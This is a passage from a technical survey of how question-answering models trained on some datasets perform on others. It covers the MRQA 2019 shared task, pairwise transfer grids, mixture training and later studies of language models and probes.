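A better control keeps the test questions fixed and changes the training data. Fisch and colleagues did this for Split II. They started with the BERT-Large baseline, already trained on Split I, fine-tuned a separate copy on each Split II dataset's development questions, and tested each copy on the same dataset's test questions. The average F1 rose by 4.6 points.

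| Dataset | Development questions | BERT-Large | BERT-Large after fine-tuning | D-Net, no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 1,503 | 43.5 | 52.1 | 61.5 |
| RelationExtraction | 2,948 | 84.7 | 90.6 | 89.0 |
| TextbookQA | 1,503 | 53.2 | 58.0 | 67.6 |
| RACE | 674 | 41.4 | 45.3 | 53.5 |
| DuoRC | 1,501 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.6 |
| BioASQ | 1,504 | 66.6 | 68.2 | 75.3 |
| Average | – | 57.4 | 62.0 | 68.9 |

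BERT-Large scores about 33 points lower on DROP than its Split I average, but training on DROP questions recovered fewer than 9 of those points. On RelationExtraction it scores 8.4 points above its Split I average, but training on that dataset still added 5.9 points, so the original model had been losing some performance there that a simple subtraction would miss.

The fine-tuned baseline overtook D-Net on RelationExtraction but stayed at least 7 points behind on each of the other five datasets. Fisch and colleagues interpreted such results using a 2019 paper by Nelson Liu, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith. According to that paper, if a few examples from a new dataset are enough to restore a model's performance, its training data lacked variety; otherwise, the model itself may be weak. Since fine-tuning closed the gap on only one dataset, Fisch and colleagues suggested that D-Net was an "overall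 stronger model", and pointed out that it also led on Split I.

D-Net beat the baseline by 7.8 points on the training datasets and by 10.7 on the held-out ones, and it did better on every held-out dataset. Its large lead on the training datasets suggests that better transfer was not its only advantage.

The fine-tuning result is weaker evidence because the development sets are so small. The largest is less than a twentieth of the size of the smallest Split I training set. If BERT-Large had caught up after so little training, that would have shown that it mainly lacked suitable examples. Its failure to catch up could mean that it is a weaker model or that 1,500 examples are too few. It caught up only on RelationExtraction, which had about twice as many development questions as any other dataset. Fisch and colleagues suggest that this is because RelationExtraction covers only a limited number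 of relations, so a small sample teaches a model a lot about it. Their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the effect of the larger sample.

The 62.0 is therefore best read as a minimum for what BERT-Large could reach with training on the target datasets. It also differs from a self-trained score, because the model had already trained on up to 75,000 questions from each Split I dataset. A proper self-trained score would need a large training set for each target dataset, and some of them, such as BioASQ, may be too small for that.

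Results from Friedman and colleagues suggest that more target data would have helped. They trained RoBERTa-base on Split I, then used small samples from each Split II dataset to train it further, setting aside half of each sample to decide when to stop. The model's average F1 on 400 reserved questions per dataset was 62.1 with a sample of 16, 63.7 with 64 and 66.2 with 256. The second fourfold increase added more than the first, so the scores had not begun to level off.

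The same experiment shows that a stronger model can start from a higher score and still lose something by not having trained on the target dataset. RoBERTa-base scores about 5 points higher than BERT-Large on both Split I and Split II's development questions. It still gained 4.1 points when the sample grew from 16 to 256, about as much as BERT-Large gained from several times more data. D-Net probably would have improved too, but Fisch and colleagues fine-tuned only their own baseline. Their comparison shows how far a little target data can compensate for a weaker model, but not how much D-Net lost by not training on the target dataset.

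The two experiments differ on where target data helps most. On BioASQ, it produced the smallest gain for BERT-Large, 1.6 points, but the largest for RoBERTa-base, 9.2. One possible reason is overlap between the training and test questions in the RoBERTa-base experiment. The same BioASQ question can appear with several abstracts, and Friedman and colleagues drew their training samples and their 400 test questions from the same pool, so some questions may have ended up in both. Without BioASQ, the average gain for RoBERTa-base falls from 4.1 to 3.1 points.

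### In-domain rank and out-of-domain rank

The systems finished in almost the same order on the training datasets as on the held-out ones. Of the eleven, five kept exactly the same rank, and the other six formed three neighbouring pairs that swapped places: Delphi with FT_XLNet, CLER with BERT-cased-whole-word, and BERT-Base with BERT-Multi-Finetune. Spearman's rank correlation measures this agreement on a scale from −1 to 1. With d as the difference between a system's two ranks and n as the number of systems,

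ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 6) / (11 × 120) ≈ 0.97

The models in each pair were less than a point apart on Split I, so even these swaps may be due to chance. In the largest swap, BERT-Multi-Finetune scored 0.5 points lower than BERT-Base in-domain but 1.8 points higher on the held-out datasets.

Ranking the systems by their Split I scores alone would have identified the winner and put nearly all the others in the right order. But eleven systems are a small sample, and they are not independent, because they all trained on the same six datasets and most started from BERT or XLNet. The two rankings might agree less for a more varied group of models.

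In-domain scores are a less reliable guide to out-of-domain performance when systems score close together. Li and colleagues built an ensemble of four BERT models that scored 84.25 on Split I, compared with 84.15 for the version of D-Net they submitted. On Split II's development questions, the ensemble scored 68.3 and the submitted version 69.7, so choosing by in-domain score would have favoured the system that did worse out of domain. In another experiment, an additional training task raised a BERT model's in-domain score by 0.3 points and lowered its out-of-domain score by 0.6.

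Better systems also had smaller gaps between the two averages: 16.2 points for BERT-Base, 14.5 for BERT-Large and 11.6 for D-Net. A straight line fitted through the eleven systems rises by about 1.3 points on the held-out datasets for each point on Split I. This could mean that stronger systems transfer better, but a system that already scores 84 on Split I has less room to improve there than on datasets where it scores 72. As a share of the points lost, the improvement was larger on Split I, where D-Net eliminated 33 per cent of the points BERT-Large lost, compared with 28 per cent on the held-out datasets. Judging whether a system is more robust than its in-domain score predicts requires a trend line fitted to many more models, and later researchers fitted such lines to hundreds.

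### Results by type of question and passage

Fisch and colleagues also grouped the twelve held-out datasets by who wrote the questions, where the passages came from, and whether the questions were written from the passage. They compared BERT-Large with D-Net in each group.

| Group | Datasets | BERT-Large | D-Net | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions by crowdworkers | 6 | 58.5 | 69.9 | 11.5 |
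| Questions by domain experts | 5 | 60.5 | 71.5 | 11.0 |
| Questions from templates | 1 | 84.7 | 88.9 | 4.2 |
| Wikipedia passages | 4 | 62.3 | 73.4 | 11.1 |
| Educational and scientific passages | 4 | 56.2 | 68.2 | 12.0 |
| Other passages | 4 | 66.8 | 76.1 | 9.3 |
| Questions written from the passage | 7 | 60.3 | 72.2 | 11.9 |
| Questions written independently | 5 | 63.8 | 73.0 | 9.2 |

The published gain for domain experts is 11.5, but the two scores beside it differ by 11.0, and the individual dataset scores also give a gain of 11.0.

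Models did not score higher on familiar kinds of passages. Wikipedia supplied the text for three of the six training datasets, yet BERT-Large did better on the "other" group, which contains film plots, web snippets, children's stories and lecture transcripts. Li and colleagues had expected D-Net to do better on passages from Wikipedia, the web and news because it had trained on such text, but it averaged 72.4 on those datasets and 72.6 on the rest. The second average also depends on a small dataset, as it would be 69.9 without QAST's 220 questions.

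The comparison between questions written from the passage and questions written independently depends just as heavily on RelationExtraction. BERT-Large averages 63.8 on the independent questions and 60.3 on the others, but without RelationExtraction, one of the five datasets in the independent group, that group's average falls to 58.6. The difference between the two groups in D-Net's gains also shrinks, from more than 2 points to about 1. Removing RelationExtraction also lowers BERT-Large's average on the Wikipedia group to 54.8, the lowest for any source of passages. Each group has too few datasets for these comparisons to show which property of a dataset makes transfer difficult.

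Li and colleagues found a larger difference when they sorted the datasets by the skill they thought each one required. D-Net averaged 79.2 on five datasets they thought mostly required matching the question to the text, and 68.7 on six they thought required reasoning. On DROP, the only one they classed as arithmetic, it scored 61.5. But D-Net did better on MCTest, a reasoning dataset, than on three of the matching datasets, BioASQ, QAMR and TREC.

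Li and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern. They class only HotpotQA among the training datasets as requiring reasoning, so D-Net had little training on such questions. Models of this type may also be badly suited to reasoning and arithmetic. The fine-tuning experiment gives some support to the first explanation in the case of DROP, where about 1,500 examples raised BERT-Large's score by 8.6 points, more than on any other dataset. But the score was still only 52.1, and it is unclear how much further it would rise with more DROP questions.

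## Training on one dataset and testing on another

Systems in the shared task trained on all six Split I datasets at once, so we can't tell from their scores which training dataset helped on which test dataset. To study this, researchers ran separate experiments in which they trained a reader on a single dataset, tested it on another, and repeated this for many pairs. This is called pairwise transfer, and its results form a grid with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset.

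Scores within one column are comparable because they come from the same questions. Scores along a row are not, because some test datasets are harder than others. Relative transfer corrects for this by dividing each score by the self-trained score for its column:

relative transfer (A → B) = score on B after training on A / self-trained score on B

A BERT reader trained on NewsQA, for example, had an EM of 60.4 on SQuAD, while one trained on SQuAD had 78.0. Relative transfer is 60.4 / 78.0, or 77 per cent. The target drop from the previous section is 17.6 points here, which is the remaining 23 per cent of 78.0.

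### Three studies of transfer

In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) trained BERT-Base on SQuAD, where it reached an F1 of 86.5, and tested it on four other datasets after removing their unanswerable questions. It scored 77.5 on QA-SRL, which asks who did what in a sentence, and 56.2 on QuAC, whose questions come from conversations about Wikipedia articles. It scored 55.3 on QA-ZRE, the source of MRQA's RelationExtraction questions, and 35.6 on TriviaQA.

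These four scores come without scores from models trained on the test dataset itself, but the same study offers a rough substitute. A BERT model that Yogatama and colleagues trained on all the datasets together scored 60.0 on QuAC and 72.5 on TriviaQA. The model trained on SQuAD reached 94 per cent of that score on QuAC but only 49 per cent on TriviaQA. Most of its drop from 86.5 on SQuAD to 56.2 on QuAC therefore probably comes from the difficulty of QuAC rather than poor transfer.

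Talmor and Berant tested many more pairs of training and test datasets. They used ten datasets and took 75,000 training examples from each of the large ones, so that a source could not do well merely by being bigger. They trained BERT-Base and DocQA, an older reader that uses recurrent networks and lacks BERT's pre-training. They measured EM and, for each test dataset, included the score of a model trained on that same dataset.

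*What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (Sen and Saffari, 2020) compared five datasets using BERT-Base, scored by F1. It kept unanswerable questions, so the model also had to recognise when the passage had no answer.

### The MultiQA grid

The table gives relative transfer for BERT on five of the large datasets, calculated from the EM scores reported by Talmor and Berant. TriviaQA here means the version that uses Google snippets as contexts.

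| Trained on | SQuAD | NewsQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | – | 69% | 16% | 62% | 49% |
| NewsQA | 77% | – | 19% | 62% | 33% |
| SearchQA | 30% | 28% | – | 88% | 21% |
| TriviaQA | 47% | 41% | 75% | – | 36% |
| HotpotQA | 70% | 56% | 38% | 61% | – |
| Self-trained EM | 78.0 | 46.0 | 52.2 | 60.7 | 24.2 |

The 20 cells average 49 per cent, so a model trained on one dataset and tested on another typically got about half as many exact matches as a model trained on the second dataset. Transfer between the two quiz datasets, SearchQA and TriviaQA, was 75 and 88 per cent, depending on the direction, but between SQuAD and SearchQA it was 16 and 30 per cent.

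Among models trained and tested on the same dataset, the HotpotQA model has the lowest score, 24.2, partly because Talmor and Berant used a harder version of HotpotQA than MRQA did. In their version, a search program supplied ten paragraphs for each question.

Pre-training improved transfer, but unevenly. Averaged over the test datasets, BERT's transfer scores were 21 per cent higher than DocQA's. Among models trained on NewsQA and tested on SQuAD, DocQA scored 41.9 and BERT 60.4. Among those trained on TriviaQA and tested on SearchQA, DocQA scored 38.5 and BERT 39.2. Talmor and Berant suggest that BERT helps most when the test passages resemble its training corpus, which includes Wikipedia but few texts like search snippets.

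### Why transfer is better in one direction

Transfer between two datasets is rarely symmetrical. BERT trained on HotpotQA and tested on SQuAD reached 70 per cent of the score it got when trained on SQuAD itself (54.5 against 78.0). In the other direction it reached only 49 per cent (11.8 against 24.2). This is probably because a model trained on HotpotQA learns to find answers among several paragraphs, which also prepares it to find them in one, while a model trained on SQuAD gets no practice in combining paragraphs or ignoring irrelevant ones. DocQA showed the same asymmetry, at 56 and 34 per cent, so the effect isn't specific to BERT.

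The same explanation seems to fit NewsQA, which has longer passages than SQuAD and more questions that require inference. Relative transfer was 77 per cent from NewsQA to SQuAD (60.4 of 78.0) and 69 per cent from SQuAD to NewsQA (31.8 of 46.0). But this asymmetry was not consistent across experiments. With DocQA it was slightly reversed, at 62 and 64 per cent, and in Sen and Saffari's grid the two directions were practically equal, at 69 and 68 per cent. BERT's pretraining on Wikipedia may have helped the model trained on NewsQA when it was tested on SQuAD more than it helped the one trained on SQuAD when it was tested on NewsQA.

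A model trained on SearchQA scores 23.3 on SQuAD, which is 30 per cent of the 78.0 scored by a model trained on SQuAD itself. Transfer is worse in the other direction, where a model trained on SQuAD scores 8.4 on SearchQA, or 16 per cent of the 52.2 scored by a model trained on SearchQA. The two datasets differ in question style, type of passage and source of answer labels, and a grid of scores alone can't separate the effects of these differences.

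Part of the asymmetry may also come from scoring, which is more lenient on SQuAD because its development questions have several accepted answers.

### What unanswerable questions change

Sen and Saffari obtained the following F1 scores, with relative transfer in brackets. The diagonal holds the self-trained scores.

| Trained on | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
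| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 46.7 (80%) | 48.7 (66%) | 20.2 (61%) | 41.1 (68%) |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 (66%) | 58.7 | 42.1 (57%) | 20.4 (61%) | 10.5 (17%) |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 (71%) | 46.3 (79%) | 73.5 | 21.6 (65%) | 24.7 (41%) |
| QuAC | 39.4 (52%) | 33.1 (56%) | 33.8 (46%) | 33.3 | 13.8 (23%) |
| NewsQA | 52.1 (69%) | 38.4 (65%) | 41.7 (57%) | 20.4 (61%) | 60.1 |

The average is 58 per cent, higher than in the MultiQA grid, but the two figures are hard to compare because F1 is more lenient than EM. Models in this grid can also get full marks on an unanswerable question by giving no answer.

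Relative transfer can make a poor result look good when the score it divides by is low, as the QuAC column shows. Every source transfers to QuAC at between 61 and 65 per cent, but the self-trained score is only 33.3, because Sen and Saffari removed the earlier turns of each conversation and many QuAC questions make little sense without them. Their SQuAD reader scored 20.2 on QuAC, against 56.2 for the SQuAD reader of Yogatama and colleagues. A major difference between the two tests is that only one kept unanswerable questions.

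Sen and Saffari also compared how many of the five readers answered each question correctly with the share of the question's words that appear in the passage. Readers, including those trained on other datasets, did better on answerable questions with more overlap. On unanswerable questions, they were more likely to return a wrong span when the overlap was high. A reader that matches words can therefore transfer fairly well to any dataset whose questions reuse the wording of the passage. More than half of the questions in SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions were answered correctly by at least three readers, while QuAC and NewsQA had more questions that one reader or none answered correctly.

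### What two datasets need to share

Talmor and Berant added the relative transfer in both directions for each pair of datasets. The sum is 1.63 for SearchQA and TriviaQA, 1.47 for SQuAD and NewsQA, and 0.46 for SQuAD and SearchQA. They then drew a map in which a higher sum pulls two datasets closer together. Datasets with web snippets formed one cluster, and those with Wikipedia passages lay near one another. They based their three factors on this map: passage language, question language and type of reasoning.

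The evidence is best for the effect of the passage, because one experiment changed only that. TriviaQA's questions come with passages from Wikipedia, Google snippets and Bing snippets, so Talmor and Berant could train on one kind of passage and test on another with the same set of questions. A reader trained on Wikipedia passages scored 48.4 on Google snippets, 80 per cent of the 60.7 scored by a reader trained on Google snippets. A reader trained on Google snippets scored 43.3 on Wikipedia passages, 86 per cent of the 50.1 scored by a reader trained on Wikipedia passages. Switching between the two search engines made little difference. On Google snippets, a reader trained on Bing snippets reached 94 per cent of the score of one trained on Google snippets, and on Bing snippets, the reader trained on Google snippets did slightly better than the one trained on Bing snippets. Changing the passage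 source can therefore lower the score by anywhere from almost nothing to about a fifth, well below the losses in most of the grid.

WikiHop provides the main evidence on question style. Like HotpotQA, it requires combining Wikipedia paragraphs, but its questions are database relations instead of sentences. A reader trained on HotpotQA scored 10.2 EM on WikiHop, against 52.9 for a reader trained on WikiHop alone, a relative transfer of 19 per cent. Talmor and Berant blame the synthetic questions, since fine-tuning on a small amount of WikiHop data raised EM from 12.6 to 50.5. But that is still below the score from training on WikiHop alone. The jump is evidence that WikiHop's questions are easy to learn from examples, but it doesn't show that the other datasets had taught the reader the necessary reasoning.

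The evidence that reasoning type affects transfer comes from DROP. The best source was HotpotQA. A model trained on it scored 9.1 on DROP, 51 per cent of the 17.9 scored by a model trained on DROP itself, while a model trained on SQuAD reached only 31 per cent. All three datasets have Wikipedia passages and questions written by crowdworkers, but only HotpotQA and DROP require several steps of reasoning. All these scores are very low, partly because the test included questions whose answers no extractive reader can return, and the two sources differ by 3.6 points.

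Apart from the TriviaQA experiment, each claim about a property therefore rests on a few pairs of datasets that also differ in other ways. The three factors fit the grid well, but Talmor and Berant identified them from the same results. A stronger test would use the factors to predict transfer for datasets outside the grid.

### Training on a mixture

Training on a mixture of datasets avoids having to choose one before knowing which transfers best to a new kind of question. Talmor and Berant took 15,000 examples from each of five large datasets to make MULTI-75K, which has as many examples as each single-source training set. They tested models trained on it on five smaller datasets outside the mixture, and also varied the mixture's size. The table gives BERT's exact match (EM) scores.

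| Test dataset | Best single source, 75,000 | Mixture, 37,000 | Mixture, 75,000 | Mixture, 375,000 | Self-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexQuestions | 35.4 (TriviaQA) | 30.9 | 34.0 | 36.1 | 30.8 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 19.7 (TriviaQA) | 17.7 | 18.2 | 20.7 | 27.1 |
| ComQA | 28.6 (TriviaQA) | 28.4 | 30.9 | 31.3 | 51.6 |
| WikiHop | 12.6 (TriviaQA) | 12.3 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 52.9 |
| DROP | 9.1 (HotpotQA) | 6.3 | 8.6 | 11.3 | 17.9 |
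| Average | 21.1 | 19.1 | 20.7 | 22.5 | 36.1 |

On average, the 75,000-example mixture came within half a point of the best single source. This comparison favours the single source, because finding the best one for each dataset requires testing on that dataset first. Talmor and Berant put the loss at 3.7 per cent for DocQA and BERT together.

They also report that generalisation improves by 26 per cent when the mixture grows from 37,000 to 375,000 examples. This averages the percentage gains on five datasets, and much of it comes from DROP, which rose from 6.3 to 11.3. The other four gained 13 per cent on average. The average EM rose by 3.4 points. On WikiHop, the model trained on the largest mixture still scored only a quarter as high as the model trained on WikiHop itself. ComplexQuestions is the exception, where every mixture beat the self-trained score, but that dataset has only about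 1,300 training examples.

Pre-training on another question answering dataset helps more when some target data is available. Talmor and Berant measured how much of a target dataset a reader needs to reach 95 per cent of the score it gets with all 75,000 examples. Readers trained only on the target data needed 86 per cent of it, while those first trained on the nearest other dataset needed 49 per cent. In half of their ten comparisons, however, training on the target data alone was better beyond 30,000 to 50,000 examples.

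Longpre and colleagues, the Apple team in the shared task, ran a similar comparison on MRQA's own data. They fine-tuned BERT-Base on each Split I dataset separately and tested every model on the development questions of Split I and Split II. The SQuAD model had the highest average EM on both splits. The SearchQA and TriviaQA models did poorly on nearly everything except their own datasets, even though SearchQA was the largest source.

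This ranking of sources seems to conflict with the table above, in which TriviaQA was the best source for four of the five small datasets. The test datasets explain much of the difference. Three of those four use web snippets, as TriviaQA does, and none of the six Split II datasets do. SQuAD is the best single source for MRQA's tests, but not necessarily in general. It can also be a useful start on other material. *Fine-Tuning BERT for Domain-Specific Question Answering* (2025) reports that readers already fine-tuned on SQuAD generally outscored those that were not on 1,203 questions collected by a university team.

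Longpre and colleagues also trained a reader on all six datasets and then fine-tuned copies of it on each dataset separately. These copies beat the readers trained on only one dataset in almost every case, and they forgot little of what they had learned from the mixture. Yogatama and colleagues had seen severe forgetting. When they trained a reader on SQuAD and then on TriviaQA, its SQuAD score fell rapidly. Training on everything in random order avoided this and left the SQuAD score at 85.4, about a point lower than training on SQuAD alone. The order of training may explain the difference, since Longpre's readers were trained on all the datasets together before they were fine-tuned on one.

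Wang and Lee (2026), in *Enhancing the QA Model through a Multi-domain Debiasing Framework*, trained a small reader, ELECTRA-small, with a method that gives less weight to questions a simple shortcut can answer. Trained on SQuAD alone, the reader had an F1 of 86.5 on SQuAD and 60.4 on AddSent, a version of SQuAD with misleading sentences. Adding HotpotQA raised these scores to 86.8 and 61.3, and then adding TriviaQA, NewsQA and Natural Questions raised them to 87.4 and 62.0. The gains are small, and the extra data may not be the only cause, because the reader trained on five datasets also learned from more teacher models and trained for fewer epochs. Wang and Lee did not test the reader on a dataset of another kind.

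### Transfer in larger language models

Relative transfer assumes that a model cannot do the task before training. This was nearly true of BERT, whose span-finding vectors start out random, but a large language model can answer many questions without fine-tuning. *Scalable In-context Ranking with Generative Models* (2025) reports scores without fine-tuning for a related task, choosing the most relevant passage for a query. A Mistral model put the right passage first for 43.5 per cent of Natural Questions queries without fine-tuning, 62.0 per cent after fine-tuning on the search dataset MS MARCO, and 76.2 per cent after fine-tuning on Natural Questions. Relative transfer is therefore 81 per cent, but fine-tuning on MS MARCO added only 18.5 points, or 57 per cent of the 32.7 points added by fine-tuning on Natural Questions. For a model fine-tuned on Natural Questions and tested on MS MARCO,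 relative transfer is 63 per cent and the share of the gain is 32 per cent.

Fine-tuning can also make a capable model worse outside its training data. In *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation*, Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues (2025) studied models that write answers using documents found by a search program. They fine-tuned three models on about 450,000 questions, nearly three-quarters of them from SQuAD, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. This collection is also called MultiQA, but it is not the one Talmor and Berant built. Another language model judged the answers.

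Llama-3-8B's share of correct answers rose from 75 to 82 per cent on SearchQA, which was not in the training mixture but resembles TriviaQA. It stayed at about 70 per cent on biomedical questions and at 49 per cent on a group of questions that depend heavily on the documents, including film questions from the same source as MRQA's DuoRC. It fell from 61 to 49 per cent on questions that need long answers. The pattern resembles the 2019 grids, except that the model lost ability it already had.

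The training answers may be the main problem, because most are only a few words long. When Misrahi and colleagues replaced them with fuller answers written by Mistral-7B, results improved on every group except general questions, where they fell slightly. They also tested Llama-3-8B on BioASQ with the correct documents supplied, which ruled out search errors. It scored 78 per cent without fine-tuning, 75 per cent after training on short answers and 81 per cent after training on Mistral's answers. Some of the apparent failure to transfer reading ability may therefore be a change in how the model phrases its answers.

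How a model is trained also affects transfer, even when the datasets stay the same. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,048 SQuAD questions, changing only three consecutive layers in each run. They tested it on SQuAD, on SQuAD-style questions about other kinds of text, and on SQuAD questions in other languages. Across learning rates, out-of-domain F1 rose almost linearly with in-domain F1 after they converted both scores to a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100. The line was steeper when training changed early layers, so a given improvement on SQuAD came with a larger improvement on the other test sets. Each test set had only 256 questions, and all of them follow SQuAD's format, so the shift is milder than most in the MultiQA grid.

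Researchers now also use pairwise transfer to study models' internal activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a model's behaviour from these activations. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) trains probes on Gemma-3 to predict, before the model answers, whether the answer will be wrong. It scores them by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On MRQA's datasets the probes scored between 0.76 and 0.81. Probes trained on medical questions averaged 0.50 on MRQA, and probes trained on MRQA averaged 0.49 on medical questions, so transfer was about chance level in both directions.

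*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports a similar limit for probes that detect unanswerable questions. In six models, probes transferred in both directions between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, another dataset that requires combining several passages, with AUROC between 0.77 and 0.90. Between SQuAD 2.0 and mathematics problems, AUROC ranged from 0.38 to 0.94 and depended on which model layer the researchers examined. When they chose the layer using only the training dataset, none of the six models met their criterion for a shared signal. Using the test datasets to help choose the layer had made transfer look better than it was.

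## What the competing systems tried and what helped

Six of the ten teams published papers about their systems. All teams had the same question answering data, so they could change only the pre-trained model, the network on top of it, the choice of training examples and the training method. Most of the gains they report are below 2 F1 points, and several come from comparisons that changed more than one thing. The choice of pre-trained model made a much bigger difference.

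### The pre-trained model

The four highest-ranked systems all used XLNet, a model released in 2019, and scored between 69.0 and 72.5 on the held-out datasets. No BERT system in the ranking scored above 66.3.

XLNet differs from BERT in both its training task and its training text. BERT predicts each masked word separately, so its prediction for one can't depend on its prediction for another. XLNet predicts the words of a text one at a time in a shuffled order, so each prediction can use the words already predicted on either side. XLNet's training text added news articles and large web collections to the books and Wikipedia text that BERT used. The competition results can't show which change mattered more.

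Longpre and colleagues compared XLNet and BERT most directly, training the base-sized version of each on the same data with the same settings. XLNet scored 79.2 in-domain against BERT's 76.8, and 61.2 against 58.0 on Split II's development questions.

Starting from a better version of BERT can also close much of the gap between the baseline and D-Net. Li and colleagues experimented with a BERT-Large model that had been pre-trained by masking whole words instead of word pieces, then trained on SQuAD 2.0 and machine-generated questions. After further training on Split I, it scored 66.4 on Split II's development questions, compared with 58.7 for the official BERT-Large baseline and 69.7 for D-Net. They left this model out of their submission, and the rules barred question answering data from outside Split I.

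Hardware also limited what teams could get out of a large model. *Generalizing Question Answering System with Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes HLTC, the XLNet system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. An ordinary graphics card had enough memory to fine-tune only 13 of XLNet's 24 layers, with inputs of 340 tokens, and the system scored 63.3 on Split II. Fine-tuning all the layers with inputs of 512 tokens on Google's specialised chips gave 65.0. The comparison is rough, because 65.0 matches the official test score while 63.3 seems to come from development questions.

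### Extra layers on top

Before BERT, the best question answering models had layers for comparing the question with the passage. Two teams added such layers to a pre-trained model, and both got lower scores. When Su and colleagues added one to XLNet, F1 fell from 63.3 to 61.7 and training took 300,000 steps instead of 100,000.

HierAtt, from Alexandria University, finished last. *Question Answering Using Hierarchical Attention on Top of BERT Features* (Osama, El-Makky and Torki, 2019) describes how the system feeds BERT-Base's output into layers that match the passage to the question, the question to the passage, and the passage to itself. HierAtt scored 56.1 on the held-out datasets, against 58.5 for the plain BERT-Base baseline. BERT already lets the question influence every passage word in each of its layers, so the added layers may have contributed little. But the team also trained HierAtt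 with a learning rate of 0.0003, ten times Baidu's, and that alone could have damaged the pre-trained weights.

Fisch and colleagues write that the HierAtt team kept BERT's weights frozen and trained only the new layers. But Osama and colleagues write that they trained BERT's weights too, and that freezing them lowered the scores considerably.

### Training on segments without an answer

Longpre and colleagues cut the Split I training contexts into 512-token segments. Of the 1.56 million segments, 47.3 per cent were negative, meaning they did not contain the answer. The negative share was under 1 per cent for SQuAD and HotpotQA, 36 per cent for Natural Questions, 49 per cent for NewsQA, 56 per cent for SearchQA and 57 per cent for TriviaQA.

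The usual practice in 2019, which the official baseline followed, was to leave negative segments (those without an answer) out of training. The model therefore never learned that a segment might not contain an answer, which can hurt its performance at test time.

Suppose a context is split into two segments, and consider only where the answer starts. In the segment with the answer, three plausible words have raw scores of 4, 3.5 and 3. The first is correct and gets a probability of 0.51. The other segment is irrelevant, but two of its words are vaguely related to the question and score 2 and 1. The probabilities in each segment must sum to one, so the first of these words gets 0.73. A reader that compares probabilities will choose it over the correct answer. Comparing raw scores would give the right result here, but training does nothing to lower raw scores in segments without the answer.

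Longpre and colleagues kept the negative segments and labelled the opening marker as both the correct start and the correct end, as Devlin and colleagues had done for unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. This trains the reader to give the marker a high score when a segment has no answer. If the marker scores 6 in the irrelevant segment above, the probability of the misleading word drops from 0.73 to 0.02. At test time the reader excludes the marker and returns the most probable span from any segment, which in this example is now the correct one.

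The table shows the effect on Split II's development questions.

| Model | Tokens per segment | EM without negatives | EM with negatives | F1 without negatives | F1 with negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 200 | 45.80 | 46.19 | 56.78 | 57.51 |
| BERT-Base | 512 | 45.59 | 46.28 | 57.40 | 58.00 |
| XLNet-Base | 200 | 43.78 | 50.04 | 52.12 | 59.68 |
| XLNet-Base | 512 | 49.59 | 50.71 | 59.61 | 61.16 |

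The gain was largest for XLNet with short segments, at 6.3 points of EM and 7.6 of F1. Shorter segments more often lack the answer, so the method should help most there. But BERT gained less than a point of F1 at either length, and Longpre and colleagues do not explain why XLNet benefited so much more.

With 512-token segments, keeping the negative segments raised XLNet's F1 by 4.2 points in-domain and 1.6 points out of domain. Contexts average more than 512 tokens in three of the six Split I datasets and two of the six in Split II, so negative segments are probably more common in-domain. Keeping them almost doubles the amount of training data, which makes training slower.

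### Choosing and ordering the training examples

Su and colleagues trained XLNet on each Split I dataset separately and tested it on Split II's development questions. Averaged over the six test datasets, the reader trained on SQuAD had an F1 of 61.5, compared with 61.0 for Natural Questions, 55.1 for NewsQA, 54.4 for HotpotQA, 48.8 for TriviaQA and 35.7 for SearchQA. The reader trained on all six training datasets averaged 63.3.

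Training on five more datasets added only 1.7 points to the score of a reader trained on SQuAD alone. Nearly all of the gain came from TextbookQA, where the reader trained on the mixture scored 62.9 and the SQuAD reader 52.9. The SQuAD reader was slightly better on DROP, BioASQ and RelationExtraction.

SearchQA and TriviaQA transferred badly, so Longpre and colleagues worried about these two datasets dominating the mixture. SearchQA has the most questions, and its long contexts produce 657,000 segments, about twice as many as any other dataset. At first they trained on every occurrence of each answer, nearly ten per question, which repeated these contexts more often. They later used one occurrence per question and capped SearchQA at 100,000 examples and the other datasets at 120,000.

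They report that sampling fewer SearchQA examples improved F1 "marginally" and give no separate figure. The change in sampling was also small. No other dataset has more than 120,000 training questions, so the caps removed only about 17,000 questions, all from SearchQA, and reduced its share of the examples from 23 to 20 per cent. The official baseline takes at most 75,000 examples from each dataset, which gives SearchQA a 17 per cent share.

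The order of the training examples had a clearer effect. Su and colleagues compared shuffling all six datasets together with training on them one after another, starting with SQuAD and ending with Natural Questions. Shuffling gave an average F1 of 63.3 on Split II, while sequential training gave 62.0, barely more than training on SQuAD alone. Sequential training did better on RACE, by 1.9 points, which Su and colleagues attribute to RACE's similarity to Natural Questions. The model seems to have adapted to the most recent dataset at the expense of the earlier ones.

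### Paraphrases made by machine translation

Longpre and colleagues also tried to enlarge the training data by back-translation, that is, by translating text into another language and back to paraphrase it. They trained a translation system between English and German and ran the questions and contexts through it. Translation can change the wording of the answer, so they had to find the answer again in the new context. If the exact wording was gone, they looked for the words whose letters most resembled the first and last words of the original answer.

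They added the paraphrases at different rates and chose examples in four ways. One was random, and the other three favoured examples that their best model answered badly. The "hard" version weighted each example by 1 − F1 + 0.01, so an example with an F1 of 0 was about a hundred times as likely to be chosen as one with an F1 of 1. The other two used 2 − F1 and 3 − F1, which favour difficult examples less strongly.

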